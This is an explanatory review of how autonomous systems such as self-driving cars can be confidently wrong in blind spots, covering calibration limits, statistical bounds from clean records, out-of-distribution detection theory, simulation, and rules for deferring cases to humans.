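# Detecting when an autonomous system is confidently wrong and handing those cases to people

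## What a blind spot is and why confidence can miss it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot or a software agent. Many such systems estimate how likely each choice is to be right, and engineers can have the system stop and ask a person when the estimate is low. This fails when the choice is wrong but the estimate is high. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A car learns to drive, turn and stop in a simulator that has no ambulances or fire engines, then meets an ambulance on a real road. Its internal description of the scene does not distinguish the ambulance from a large white car, so it "will confidently keep driving" when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator would not help, because driving on near a large white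 car is always correct there.

The example was hypothetical in 2018, but it has real counterparts now. In a letter to developers of driverless vehicles dated July 8, 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the failures that prompted the letter included driving into active emergency scenes and not recognizing flashing lights, flares, smoke or traffic cones. An onlooker cannot tell from such a failure whether the car's software was confident, because it may have detected something odd but had no good response.

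### The terms

Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its own output being right. Calibration means that this probability matches the share of outputs that are right. For yes-or-no predictions, the answer should be yes in 80% of the cases that a calibrated model scores 0.8 (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025, *MCGrad*).

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) classify a model's errors by its confidence. A known unknown is a case where confidence is low, so the system can flag it. An unknown unknown, or confident error, is a wrong output given with high confidence. In their example, an image classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour alone perfectly separates the animals in this training set, so the classifier may learn colour rather than features such as noses and whiskers. It would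 then label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

A confident error is a single event, while a blind spot is a kind of situation in which the system acts wrongly because its training or inputs lack something that matters. White dogs are a blind spot of that classifier, and each mislabelled white dog is a confident error. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that confident errors cluster this way when they come from a systematic gap in the training data. The assumption matters because if the errors fell at random, finding one would not help to find others.

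Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) give an exact definition in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*. An observation, meaning the description of the scene that the system works from, is a blind spot if the system's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces that observation. The definition doesn't depend on how often this happens, so a car that acts well next to large white vehicles 999 times in 1,000 still has a blind spot there.

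A blind spot can also look ordinary. One family of warning methods looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that never or almost never appeared in the training data. But if the ambulance produces the same input as a large white car, that input is ordinary, and these methods will miss it.

Terminology varies across the field. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) uses "unknown unknown" for a state whose existence the learning program had no record of, whether or not an error follows. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) uses "blindspot" for any subset of images that a person could describe in words and on which a classifier does significantly worse, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

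### How a good average hides a bad region

Suppose a car meets 1,000 large white vehicles, and each time its software gives a confidence of 0.98 that driving on is right. Of these, 980 are ordinary cars and vans, and 20 are ambulances with their sirens on. Driving on is right 980 times in 1,000, so the software's confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, even though driving on is wrong for every ambulance.

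Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a medical example of this. A calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, and 60% of them do have cancer. Yet the group might consist of two equal-sized subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. In their analysis, *S* is the model's score, *Q* is the true probability given everything in the input, and *C* is the average of *Q* over all inputs that receive the same score. Calibration requires only that *S* equal *C*, and it doesn't limit how widely *Q* varies around *C*. They call the loss from this variation the grouping loss. Under the Brier score, a standard penalty based on the squared distance between a stated probability and the outcome, the grouping loss is the variance of *Q* among inputs with the same score.

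In the cancer case, each subgroup lies 0.4 from the average, so the variance of *Q* is 0.16. In the ambulance case, if the car's camera picks up the flashing lights, *Q* is 1 for ordinary vehicles and 0 for ambulances, so the variance is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. The variance is smaller in the ambulance case even though the car is wrong about every ambulance, because ambulances are rare and an average over all cases gives them little weight.

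The problem is worse if the car's input contains no trace of the lights. Nothing in the input then distinguishes the ambulances from the other vehicles, so *Q* is 0.98 for each of the 1,000 vehicles and the grouping loss falls to zero. The car still drives on past 20 ambulances, even though its confidence is the best figure that anyone could compute from that input.

When the input does contain the missing information, the problem occurs in practice as well as in theory. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in existing vision and language networks by estimating a lower bound on it, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

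One fix is to require calibration within subgroups as well as overall, which is called multicalibration. Tax and colleagues built a method that needs only a list of features and finds the badly calibrated regions itself, and Meta runs it on hundreds of production models. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports tests on US census survey data and data from a 1998 data-mining contest, where subgroup checks in most cases exposed miscalibration that the whole-population measure had missed. But someone must still choose the groups, or at least the features that define them, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes that groups nobody chose can go unexamined. Ambulances could be missed this way, because an engineer who had thought to list them would probably have put them in the simulator already.

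### Three sources of blind spots

The ambulance example has changed from one telling to the next, and the changes matter because they call for different repairs.

A car can have a blind spot because its sensors cannot tell two situations apart. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* (Matheson, 2019), an MIT News article on the research, describes a car without the sensors to distinguish a large white car from an ambulance with flashing red lights. Both produce the same input, which researchers call aliasing, and provably no amount of data recorded through those sensors will separate them. The car needs a better sensor or a helper, human or machine, that has one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that a camera detects colour, which lidar (ranging by laser) misses, while lidar detects three-dimensional shape.

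*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) gives a different version of the ambulance example. The car's sensors are rich enough to pick up the signs of an ambulance, but no ambulance appeared in training. Those signs therefore never affected whether an action was right, and the car learned to ignore them, along with the colour of trees and buildings. The gap is in the data, as with the white dog, so new examples can close it if somebody knows which ones to collect.

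The simulator may also misrepresent the world, even in situations it includes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots that learn in simulation, sorts the discrepancies into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. Simulators usually treat robot limbs as rigid, though real ones bend and vibrate under load. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and with age, so a real motor can deliver less force than it did in simulation. They typically reduce people to simple agents with preset movements, which is a concern when training a car to drive among pedestrians. Aljalbout and colleagues add that a learned controller can score very well in simulation purely by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. This success could also inflate the controller's confidence, since that confidence is based on simulated experience that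 doesn't match the real world.

A single failure can have more than one of these causes. A simulator without ambulances differs from the world and also leaves a situation out of the data. If the car has no colour camera, adding ambulances to the simulator won't help, so it makes sense to check first whether the system receives the information it needs.

### Detecting, handing over, learning

Research on blind spots involves three tasks. The first is to detect when the system may be wrong, which can be done by the system or by something that monitors it. The second is to hand that case to a person for a decision, which papers also call deferral, escalation or a query. The third is to use the person's answer to help the system handle similar cases better.

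Blind spots are hard to detect because the system may be just as confident when it is wrong, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else. Ramakrishnan and colleagues get it from an oracle, their word for a person, or a program standing in for one, that supplies correct judgements in an experiment. An oracle can supply corrections or demonstrations. With a self-driving car, a person gives corrections by sitting behind the wheel and taking over when the car acts unacceptably. In a demonstration, the person drives and the car's software compares each of the person's actions with what it would have done. Corrections are more informative but need constant supervision. A mismatch in a demonstration is weak evidence by itself, because two different actions can both be acceptable.

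Handing a case to a person helps only if the person does better than the system, and they may not. In the 2019 paper, the human helper recognizes ambulances but is uneasy on motorways among large trucks, where the car drives well. Handing over every doubtful case would then replace the car's blind spots with the person's.

Changing the car's behaviour after each correction backfires in aliased situations, which the car cannot tell apart. A car that learns to pull over for ambulances will also pull over for every large white van. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore have the car learn a map of its probable blind spots and ask for help there.

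### Counting misses and needless handovers

Precision and recall measure how well a warning signal works. Precision is the share of flagged cases that needed a flag, and recall is the share of cases needing a flag that received one.

A warning signal for the same 1,000 large white vehicles, 20 of them ambulances, might pick up a clue such as other traffic moving aside. If it flags 40 vehicles and 16 of them are ambulances, its precision is 16/40, or 0.40, and its recall is 16/20, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.64/1.20, or about 0.53. The handover rate, the share of all cases passed to a person, is 4%.

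Accuracy would be misleading here because a signal that never flags anything is correct for about 98% of vehicles but misses every ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues judge their predictions by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because it stays low unless both are reasonably high. Flagging every vehicle, for example, gives perfect recall but a precision of 0.02, so the F1 score is about 0.04.

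In the four missed ambulance cases, the car drives on and may delay a patient or cause a crash. The 24 needless handovers take up a person's time and hold up the car while it waits, and a person who receives mostly false alarms may stop reading them closely. Signals that react to anything unfamiliar are especially likely to cause needless handovers. The 2019 paper notes that real streets differ from simulated ones in countless ways that don't affect how to drive, so a detector that flagged any difference would have low precision.

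Lakkaraju and colleagues score each query as 1 if it uncovers a confident error and 0 if it does not, then subtract γ × cost. Both the query's cost and γ lie between 0 and 1, and γ sets how heavily the cost counts. The average gain per query is therefore precision minus the average of γ × cost. At a precision of 0.40, the average gain is positive as long as the average weighted cost is below 0.40.

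The F1 score gives a missed case the same weight as a needless handover, which is hard to defend on a road. Suppose a second signal flags 190 vehicles and catches 19 of the 20 ambulances. Its F1 score is about 0.18, a third of the first signal's. But if missing an ambulance is as bad as 100 needless handovers, the first signal's mistakes are equivalent to 424 needless handovers (four misses and 24 false alarms), and the second's to 271 (one miss and 171 false alarms). The F1 score is useful for comparing methods on the same task, but which method to install depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and researchers often have to guess at that.

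### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these tasks is of very uneven kinds. A theorem can prove that no method can reach some goal, but only under its stated assumptions. Benchmarks allow fair comparison because they run many warning signals on the same cases with known answers. However, their designers had to think of those cases first, and a blind spot is by nature something that nobody thought of. In a simulated experiment, the researchers know every true blind spot and can count exactly how many a method finds, though the oracle is usually a program that never tires or gets distracted. Experiments on physical robots add real sensors and friction, generally with far fewer trials. Studies of people are needed to find out whether they notice a flagged case in time and decide it well. Records from deployed vehicles show what happens in traffic, but they include only the failures that somebody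 noticed and reported, so they give a poor idea of how many went unseen.

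## What theory says training data and simulation cannot reveal

### When two situations give the same input

A warning signal calculated only from the car's own input cannot detect some blind spots. Let *O* be the function that turns a real situation into the input the car receives. Let *g* be any score the car calculates from that input, such as its confidence, a measure of how unusual the scene looks, or the disagreement among several networks. If an ambulance *a* and a white van *v* are aliased, meaning *O*(*a*) = *O*(*v*), then *g*(*O*(*a*)) = *g*(*O*(*v*)). A rule that hands a case over when the score passes a threshold will therefore flag both vehicles or neither, whatever the threshold.

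Suppose the car receives the same input 1,000 times, and 10 of those times the other vehicle is an ambulance. If the car asks for help every time, it catches all 10 ambulances but makes 990 needless handovers, and if it never asks, it misses all 10. Asking at random doesn't help, because a car that asks half the time will on average catch 5 ambulances and make 495 needless handovers, which is still 99 for each ambulance. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if missing an ambulance is more than 99 times as bad as a needless handover.

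The proof applies only when the inputs are identical. A microphone that picks up the siren would distinguish the two cases, and so would a memory of the last ten seconds if other drivers had begun to pull over. A better simulator would not help, because one that reproduces the car's sensors faithfully also reproduces the aliasing.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that one "unacceptable" label from a person proves that an aliased input is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can rule that out, since the next vehicle to produce that input might be the ambulance. In the example above, 1% of the vehicles are ambulances. A person who checked 100 of them at random would have a 37% chance of seeing no ambulance (0.99¹⁰⁰). After 300 checks, that chance would still be about 5%.

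### What a clean record can prove

The last figure follows from the rule of three in statistics. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. So *n* trials without the event rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 operations. After 300 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above 1%. A rate of 0.5% is still quite possible, because it would produce such a record 22% of the time.

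Road safety involves far lower rates. In 2013, 1.09 people died in US traffic for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that they are no worse than human drivers. That distance is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

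That is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. The fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to show with 95% confidence that the cars have 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. That distance would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock's figures show that measuring the rate of more common events takes much less driving.

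| Miles needed to... | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| show a rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

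When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By February 2026, Waymo (2026), which grew out of Google's project, was reporting nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. That is more than the table's 161 million miles for injuries but less than its 275 million for deaths. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate.

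The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in a mailing-list post by Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that these sums also require the system, environment and pattern of driving to stay the same while the miles accumulate. Strictly, then, miles driven by last year's software are evidence only about that software. In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026), a researcher named Guo warns of selection bias, because companies choose safer settings for their first deployments. A low crash rate there is weak evidence about blind spots elsewhere. Deploying more widely would supply the missing evidence, but it would also expose the public to the cars' mistakes. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concedes that accurate measurement may be impossible until a great many of the cars are on the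 road.

The relevant sample size for a blind spot is the number of times the car has met a particular kind of situation, which is much smaller than its mileage. If a certain kind of emergency scene occurs once in a million miles, 200 million miles contain about 200 of them. Even if the car handled all 200 correctly, its failure rate in such scenes could still be 1.5%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining rule-of-three limits for separate kinds of situation compounds their pessimism. With 20 equally common kinds of situation and 1,000 clean trials of each, the limit for each kind is 0.3%, and averaging the limits gives 0.3% for driving as a whole. Treating the same record as 20,000 clean trials gives 0.015%, which is a better limit for the overall rate. But it doesn't rule out a failure rate close to 0.3% in any one kind of situation, and that kind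 could be the blind spot.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

These calculations start from an event that somebody has already named, such as a death or a failure to pull over. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised, covers kinds of event that have never been seen. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds that do not appear in a sample. The estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) sets out the mathematics.

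Suppose a company records 10,000 unusual events on the road and sorts them into kinds, and 60 of the kinds occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a kind not in the records is 60/10,000, or about 0.6%. The reasoning is that each of those 60 events would have been new to someone who had seen the other 9,999, while every other event would have been of a kind they had already seen.

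In fuzzing, software testers feed a program many automatically generated inputs to try to make it fail, and they must decide when to stop. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* also uses Good–Turing, to estimate the risk that remains when no input has exposed a fault. The same reasoning applies to cars if each undiscovered fault would show up as a new kind of event, because the chance of a new fault is then at most the chance of a new kind of event.

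Good–Turing doesn't identify or count the missing kinds. A missing mass of 0.6% might be a single kind of event, or 6,000 kinds that each have a one-in-a-million chance. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the records. If an ambulance in rain and an ambulance in fog count as separate kinds, more kinds will occur only once and the estimate will rise. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, hold that real roads can always produce a new type of scenario, so no list of types is complete.

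A more serious problem for blind spots is that somebody has to tell the kinds of event apart. If the company sorts events by the car's own input, it will file an aliased ambulance under large white cars, and the ambulance won't count as a new kind in the estimate. The calculation can reveal aliasing only if the records include information the car lacks, such as notes from a person who was watching.

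### When a detector can learn to recognize the unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detectors try to recognize new kinds of input as they arrive. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible in principle. In their setup, a detector trains only on familiar data and then faces a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in unknown proportions. They call detection learnable if some training method gets ever closer to the best available detector as the amount of familiar data grows. The same method must work for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in the family under study, because nobody knows in advance which one the system will meet.

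Detection is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, so that the same input could be either. (The proof requires that the available detectors can get arbitrarily close to zero errors on familiar data and on unfamiliar data, though not necessarily with the same detector.) Where they overlap, the best decision depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and where they fall, and the training data contain no information about either. Aliasing means that even the best detector will make mistakes, and Fang and colleagues showed that training also cannot be relied on to find that detector.

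Removing the overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is still not learnable under these conditions:

- The set of detectors has limited capacity. (Technically, it has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a set of classifiers can fit.)
- For every input, at least one detector in the set would flag it.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept as familiar.

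For ordinary fully connected neural networks, they found that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that this result is of little practical help to a car's designers.

The positive results on detecting unfamiliar inputs require further assumptions. Designers have a limited number of familiar datasets. In that case, if the inputs lie within a bounded range, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can be close to the best on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might come with it. With a suitable set of detectors, detection is also learnable when every unfamiliar input lies at least some fixed distance from every familiar one. A system that trains on handwritten digits and then meets photographs of textures roughly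 satisfies this distance condition. When the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones, detection may not be learnable, and Fang and colleagues left a full theory of that case open.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) checked whether the difficulty comes from having to set a threshold in a longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They replaced the error rate with the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. They again found impossibility results and concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

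Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the training method keep collecting examples until it has enough, instead of fixing the number beforehand. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated by a gap wider than some known distance τ, their method in effect accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the familiar region. They also got positive results without a minimum gap by making other assumptions, such as that the data are spread smoothly. But they proved that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough by itself, even when the number of examples isn't fixed beforehand, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They suggest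 that detectors may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data have convenient properties, such as a clear gap.

The ambulance does not fit the favourable case well. On camera, it looks like a large white vehicle with a few coloured patches, so it may be closer to the familiar vans than an oddly pruned tree is to the familiar trees. If so, a detector with a large threshold τ would miss the ambulance, and one with a τ small enough to flag it would also flag the harmless tree.

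### Randomized and generated simulation

If unfamiliar cases are hard to recognize, designers can try to make them familiar before the car meets them. In domain randomization, an established method, engineers choose a range for each thing that might differ between the simulator and the world, such as lighting, surface colours, friction and sensor noise. The simulator draws a random value from every range at the start of each practice run, so the system has to learn behaviour that works across all the ranges. The real world may then be just one more variation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite an earlier project in which randomized synthetic data improved a robot's grasping of real objects.

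A simulator can produce an enormous number of variations and still omit the one that matters. Thirty settings with ten values each give 10³⁰ possible worlds, but if no setting adds an emergency vehicle, none of those worlds contains one. Randomization could even make this blind spot worse, because it trains a system to ignore whatever varies without affecting the right action. If the designers randomize the paint and roof fittings of ordinary vehicles, a self-driving car may learn to ignore red lights on a roof.

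Generative simulators depend less on such lists. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics, a trade publication, that traditional simulators "are constrained by the on-road data they collect". The Waymo World Model, a simulator that Waymo announced in February 2026, is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce the readings its cars' sensors would give, including camera images and lidar.

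With Waymo's simulation model, an engineer can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and its users, or start from a recorded drive and change what the car does. The company's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant. The model generates sensor readings that follow from the car's movements, so engineers can ask, for example, whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it actually yielded. Waymo says that methods that only reconstruct a recorded drive break down visually when the new route strays too far from the original.

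There is a strong case for rehearsing rare events in simulation. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would have occurred only about 20 times in Waymo's real driving, and staging a wrong-way truck on a public road would be too dangerous. A simulator can easily produce thousands of such events without hurting anyone, and engineers can replay the same scene after changing the software. The videos used to train Genie 3 also contribute things that Waymo's fleet has never encountered, which domain randomization can't do unless an engineer adds them.

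Suppose a self-driving car gets through 3,000 simulated encounters with wrong-way trucks without a failure. The rule of three then puts its failure rate below 0.1%, but only for trucks as the simulator generates them. Let *r* be the true failure rate on real roads, *s* the true failure rate in the simulator, and *m* the rate measured in simulated runs. The error in using *m* to predict *r* is at most |*m* − *s*| + |*s* − *r*|. More runs shrink the first term but don't affect the second, which comes from differences between the simulator and real roads.

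The content of the scenes also has to come from somewhere. Somebody at Waymo had to think of asking for an elephant. If the fleet has never scanned one with lidar, the simulated readings are extrapolated from video and from other objects. Waymo claims the highest realism for simulations converted from camera footage, because those start from real events. A generated ambulance is useful only if the test checks for the right response, because a car that drives on past the ambulance will pass a test that counts only collisions.

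To measure the gap between *s* and *r*, researchers would have to run the same driving software through matched situations in the simulator and on the road, then compare the outcomes. Waymo's announcement gives no such figure. Close agreement in everyday traffic would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show that the simulator is accurate for rare events, which are the main reason for building it.

The rule of three also applies to these comparisons. If the simulated and real outcomes agree in all 300 matched trials, they could still disagree in 1% of cases. For an emergency scene that occurs once in a million miles, collecting 300 real examples would take about 300 million miles of ordinary driving. Testers can collect examples faster by staging scenes on a closed track, and the Virginia Tech researchers propose a standard "curriculum" of tests, including uncommon scenarios, to use limited track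 time well.

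## What theory says about when to hand a case to a person

### The cost of an error and the cost of asking

Road tests and simulation leave some blind spots undiscovered, so a system in use needs a rule for deciding when to act and when to ask a person. The standard rule compares expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the system's choice is wrong, *E* the loss from an error and *A* the loss from asking. The expected loss is *p* × *E* if the system decides, and *A* if it hands the case to a person who is always right. The system should therefore hand the case over when *p* × *E* > *A*, or *p* > *A*/*E*. If *E* is 100 and *A* is 2, the threshold is a 2% chance of error.

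This is Chow's rule. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost model to a 1970 paper by Chow, though Chow (1957) had already given weights to errors, rejections and correct answers when designing character-reading machines. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version in which the cost of asking can vary from case to case. Stopping to ask is more disruptive on a motorway than in a car park, so, all else being equal, a car should tolerate more risk on the motorway before it asks.

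The system only needs to know which side of the threshold *p* falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If the threshold is a 2% chance of error, a system that is more than 98% likely to be right can go ahead without working out whether the figure is 98.5% or 99.9%.

Chow also found that each further handover prevents fewer errors than the last. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates this result as a rule that the slope of the curve relating errors to handovers equals the threshold. At a threshold of 2%, each borderline case has a 2% chance of error, so preventing one more error takes 50 more handovers, compared with 200 at a threshold of 0.5%.

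If the person can also be wrong, with probability *q*, handing over costs *A* + *q* × *E*, and the system should hand over when *p* − *q* > *A*/*E*. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a cost of the same form, a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed charge. If the person is wrong 5% of the time, handing over costs 2 + 5 = 7, and the threshold rises from 2% to 7%. If the person is wrong more often than the system, handing over isn't worthwhile even if asking is free.

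### Why the rule fails on confident errors

Suppose a wrong decision carries a loss of 100 and asking a person carries a loss of 2. A system reports 99.5% confidence in a kind of situation where it is right only 60% of the time. It calculates that keeping the case has an expected loss of 0.5% × 100 = 0.5, which is less than 2, so it keeps the case. The true expected loss is 40% × 100 = 40. Over 100 such cases, the predicted loss is 50 and the actual loss is about 4,000. Asking a person every time would have led to a loss of 200, or 700 if the person is wrong 5% of the time.

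The rule is correct but is given the wrong probability. Tightening the threshold is a poor remedy because it would have to fall below 0.5% to catch these cases, and the system would then also ask a person about every case in which 99.5% confidence is justified.

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's analysis assumes complete knowledge of probabilities that are usually unknown. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. For example, if a car is overconfident when it classifies something as an ordinary vehicle, engineers could require 99.9% confidence for that class alone. But they would need enough known errors to identify that class, and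 the stricter threshold would also send the engineers many ordinary vans.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the optimal rule for when a given model should hand off a case in terms of the divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This divergence is large in the model's blind spots, but the model cannot compute it from its own output.

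Good calibration doesn't solve the problem either. In the first section's example, 20 of the 1,000 large white vehicles are ambulances, and the car has a calibrated confidence of 0.98 for every vehicle. Driving on every time gives a total loss of 20 × 100 = 2,000, and asking every time gives 1,000 × 2 = 2,000. The two options are tied under Chow's rule, and any chance of human error makes driving on the better choice. Asking only about the 20 ambulances would reduce the loss to 40, but no threshold can pick them out because all 1,000 vehicles have the same score.

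### Learning when the person would do better

Chow's rule takes the system's predictions as given and assigns a fixed penalty to asking a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that a system should also learn where the person is strong or weak. They imagine a model that detects melanoma but is inaccurate on a rare unpigmented form. The model's uncertainty is a reason to pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on that form, the model should make the prediction itself.

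They call their approach learning to defer. Let *s* be 1 if the system defers on a training case and 0 if it answers. The loss on that case is

(1 − *s*) × loss(truth, system's answer) + *s* × loss(truth, person's answer).

Training adds this up over all cases and adjusts both the system's answers and its choices of *s* to make the total small. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach, with a fixed penalty for each handoff, is the special case in which the person's loss is always the same.

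Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the optimal rule for a loss that counts errors. The system should defer on an input if the probability that the person will be right is at least as high as the probability of the system's most likely answer. Adding a penalty for asking the person gives the formula *p* − *q* > *A*/*E* again.

A neural network can't easily learn this rule by counting errors, because training makes small adjustments to reduce the loss, and a small adjustment usually doesn't change the number of errors. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if the function that minimizes its average value makes the same decisions as the best rule for the original loss. Without consistency, a system could minimize the surrogate perfectly and still defer on the wrong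 cases.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives a probability to every answer, including "defer", and the loss on each training case is

−log(probability of the correct answer) − *c* × log(probability of "defer"),

where *c* is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 otherwise. The network is always rewarded for favouring the correct answer, and it is rewarded for favouring "defer" only when the person was right.

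Suppose that for some input "drive on" is correct 70% of the time and "pull over" 30%, and that the person is right 95% of the time. The surrogate loss is lowest when the network's outputs are these three numbers divided by their sum, 1.95, which gives 0.36 for "drive on", 0.15 for "pull over" and 0.49 for "defer". "Defer" is the largest, so the system asks the person, which agrees with the best rule. If the person were right only 60% of the time, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system would drive on, which also agrees with the best rule.

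The consistency proof covers every possible function, but a real network can represent only some of them and is trained on limited data. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* discusses guarantees for restricted sets of models.

Training the model and the deferral rule together can also help when the model is too simple to fit the whole population well. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with a majority group that the expert classifies perfectly and a minority group that a simple model could classify well. A simple model trained alone on everyone has to fit both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained together with a deferral rule, it can fit the minority group while the rule sends the majority to the expert.

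For this kind of training, each example needs the input, the correct answer and a person's decision. Madras and colleagues suggest that the decisions can come from many people, since people's decisions tend to follow common patterns. Later work studies less convenient conditions. For example, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers a set of experts that varies. If the examples include no emergency scenes, the system can't learn that people handle such scenes better.

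### Guarantees for systems that may ask for help

Other theoretical work studies systems that can ask questions while in use, and proves limits on how often they will be wrong and how often they will ask. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) defined a strict version called KWIK learning. The learner begins with a set of hypotheses that must include the true rule, and an adversary may choose the inputs. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or say "I don't know" and observe the correct answer, possibly with noise. The chance that it ever gives an inaccurate answer must be at most δ, and the total number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a fixed limit.

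A simple method works when the set of hypotheses is finite and the answers contain no noise. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far, replies when they all agree, and asks when any two disagree. Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most one fewer question than there are hypotheses. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one customer starts fights unless a particular peacemaker is present. With 10 customers, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner asks at most 89 questions. Memorizing the outcome for every possible group of customers could take 1,024.

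Banning mistakes can force a learner to ask far more questions. Suppose the true rule is that certain features, out of *n* yes-or-no features, must all be present. A learner that is allowed to guess can learn this rule with *n* + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) questions. For 40 features, that is 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions.

In KWIK learning, a mistake counts as a failure but has no lasting consequences. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent whose actions can change everything that follows, with a mentor who can act in its place. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world and updates these probabilities as it observes more. It selects the most likely models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, and picks the plan with the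 best worst-case result among them. A higher β includes more models and makes the agent more cautious.

The agent decides whether to ask by sampling one model of the world and one of the mentor according to their current probabilities. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's expected result in that world beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero, but they gave no figure for how long either takes.

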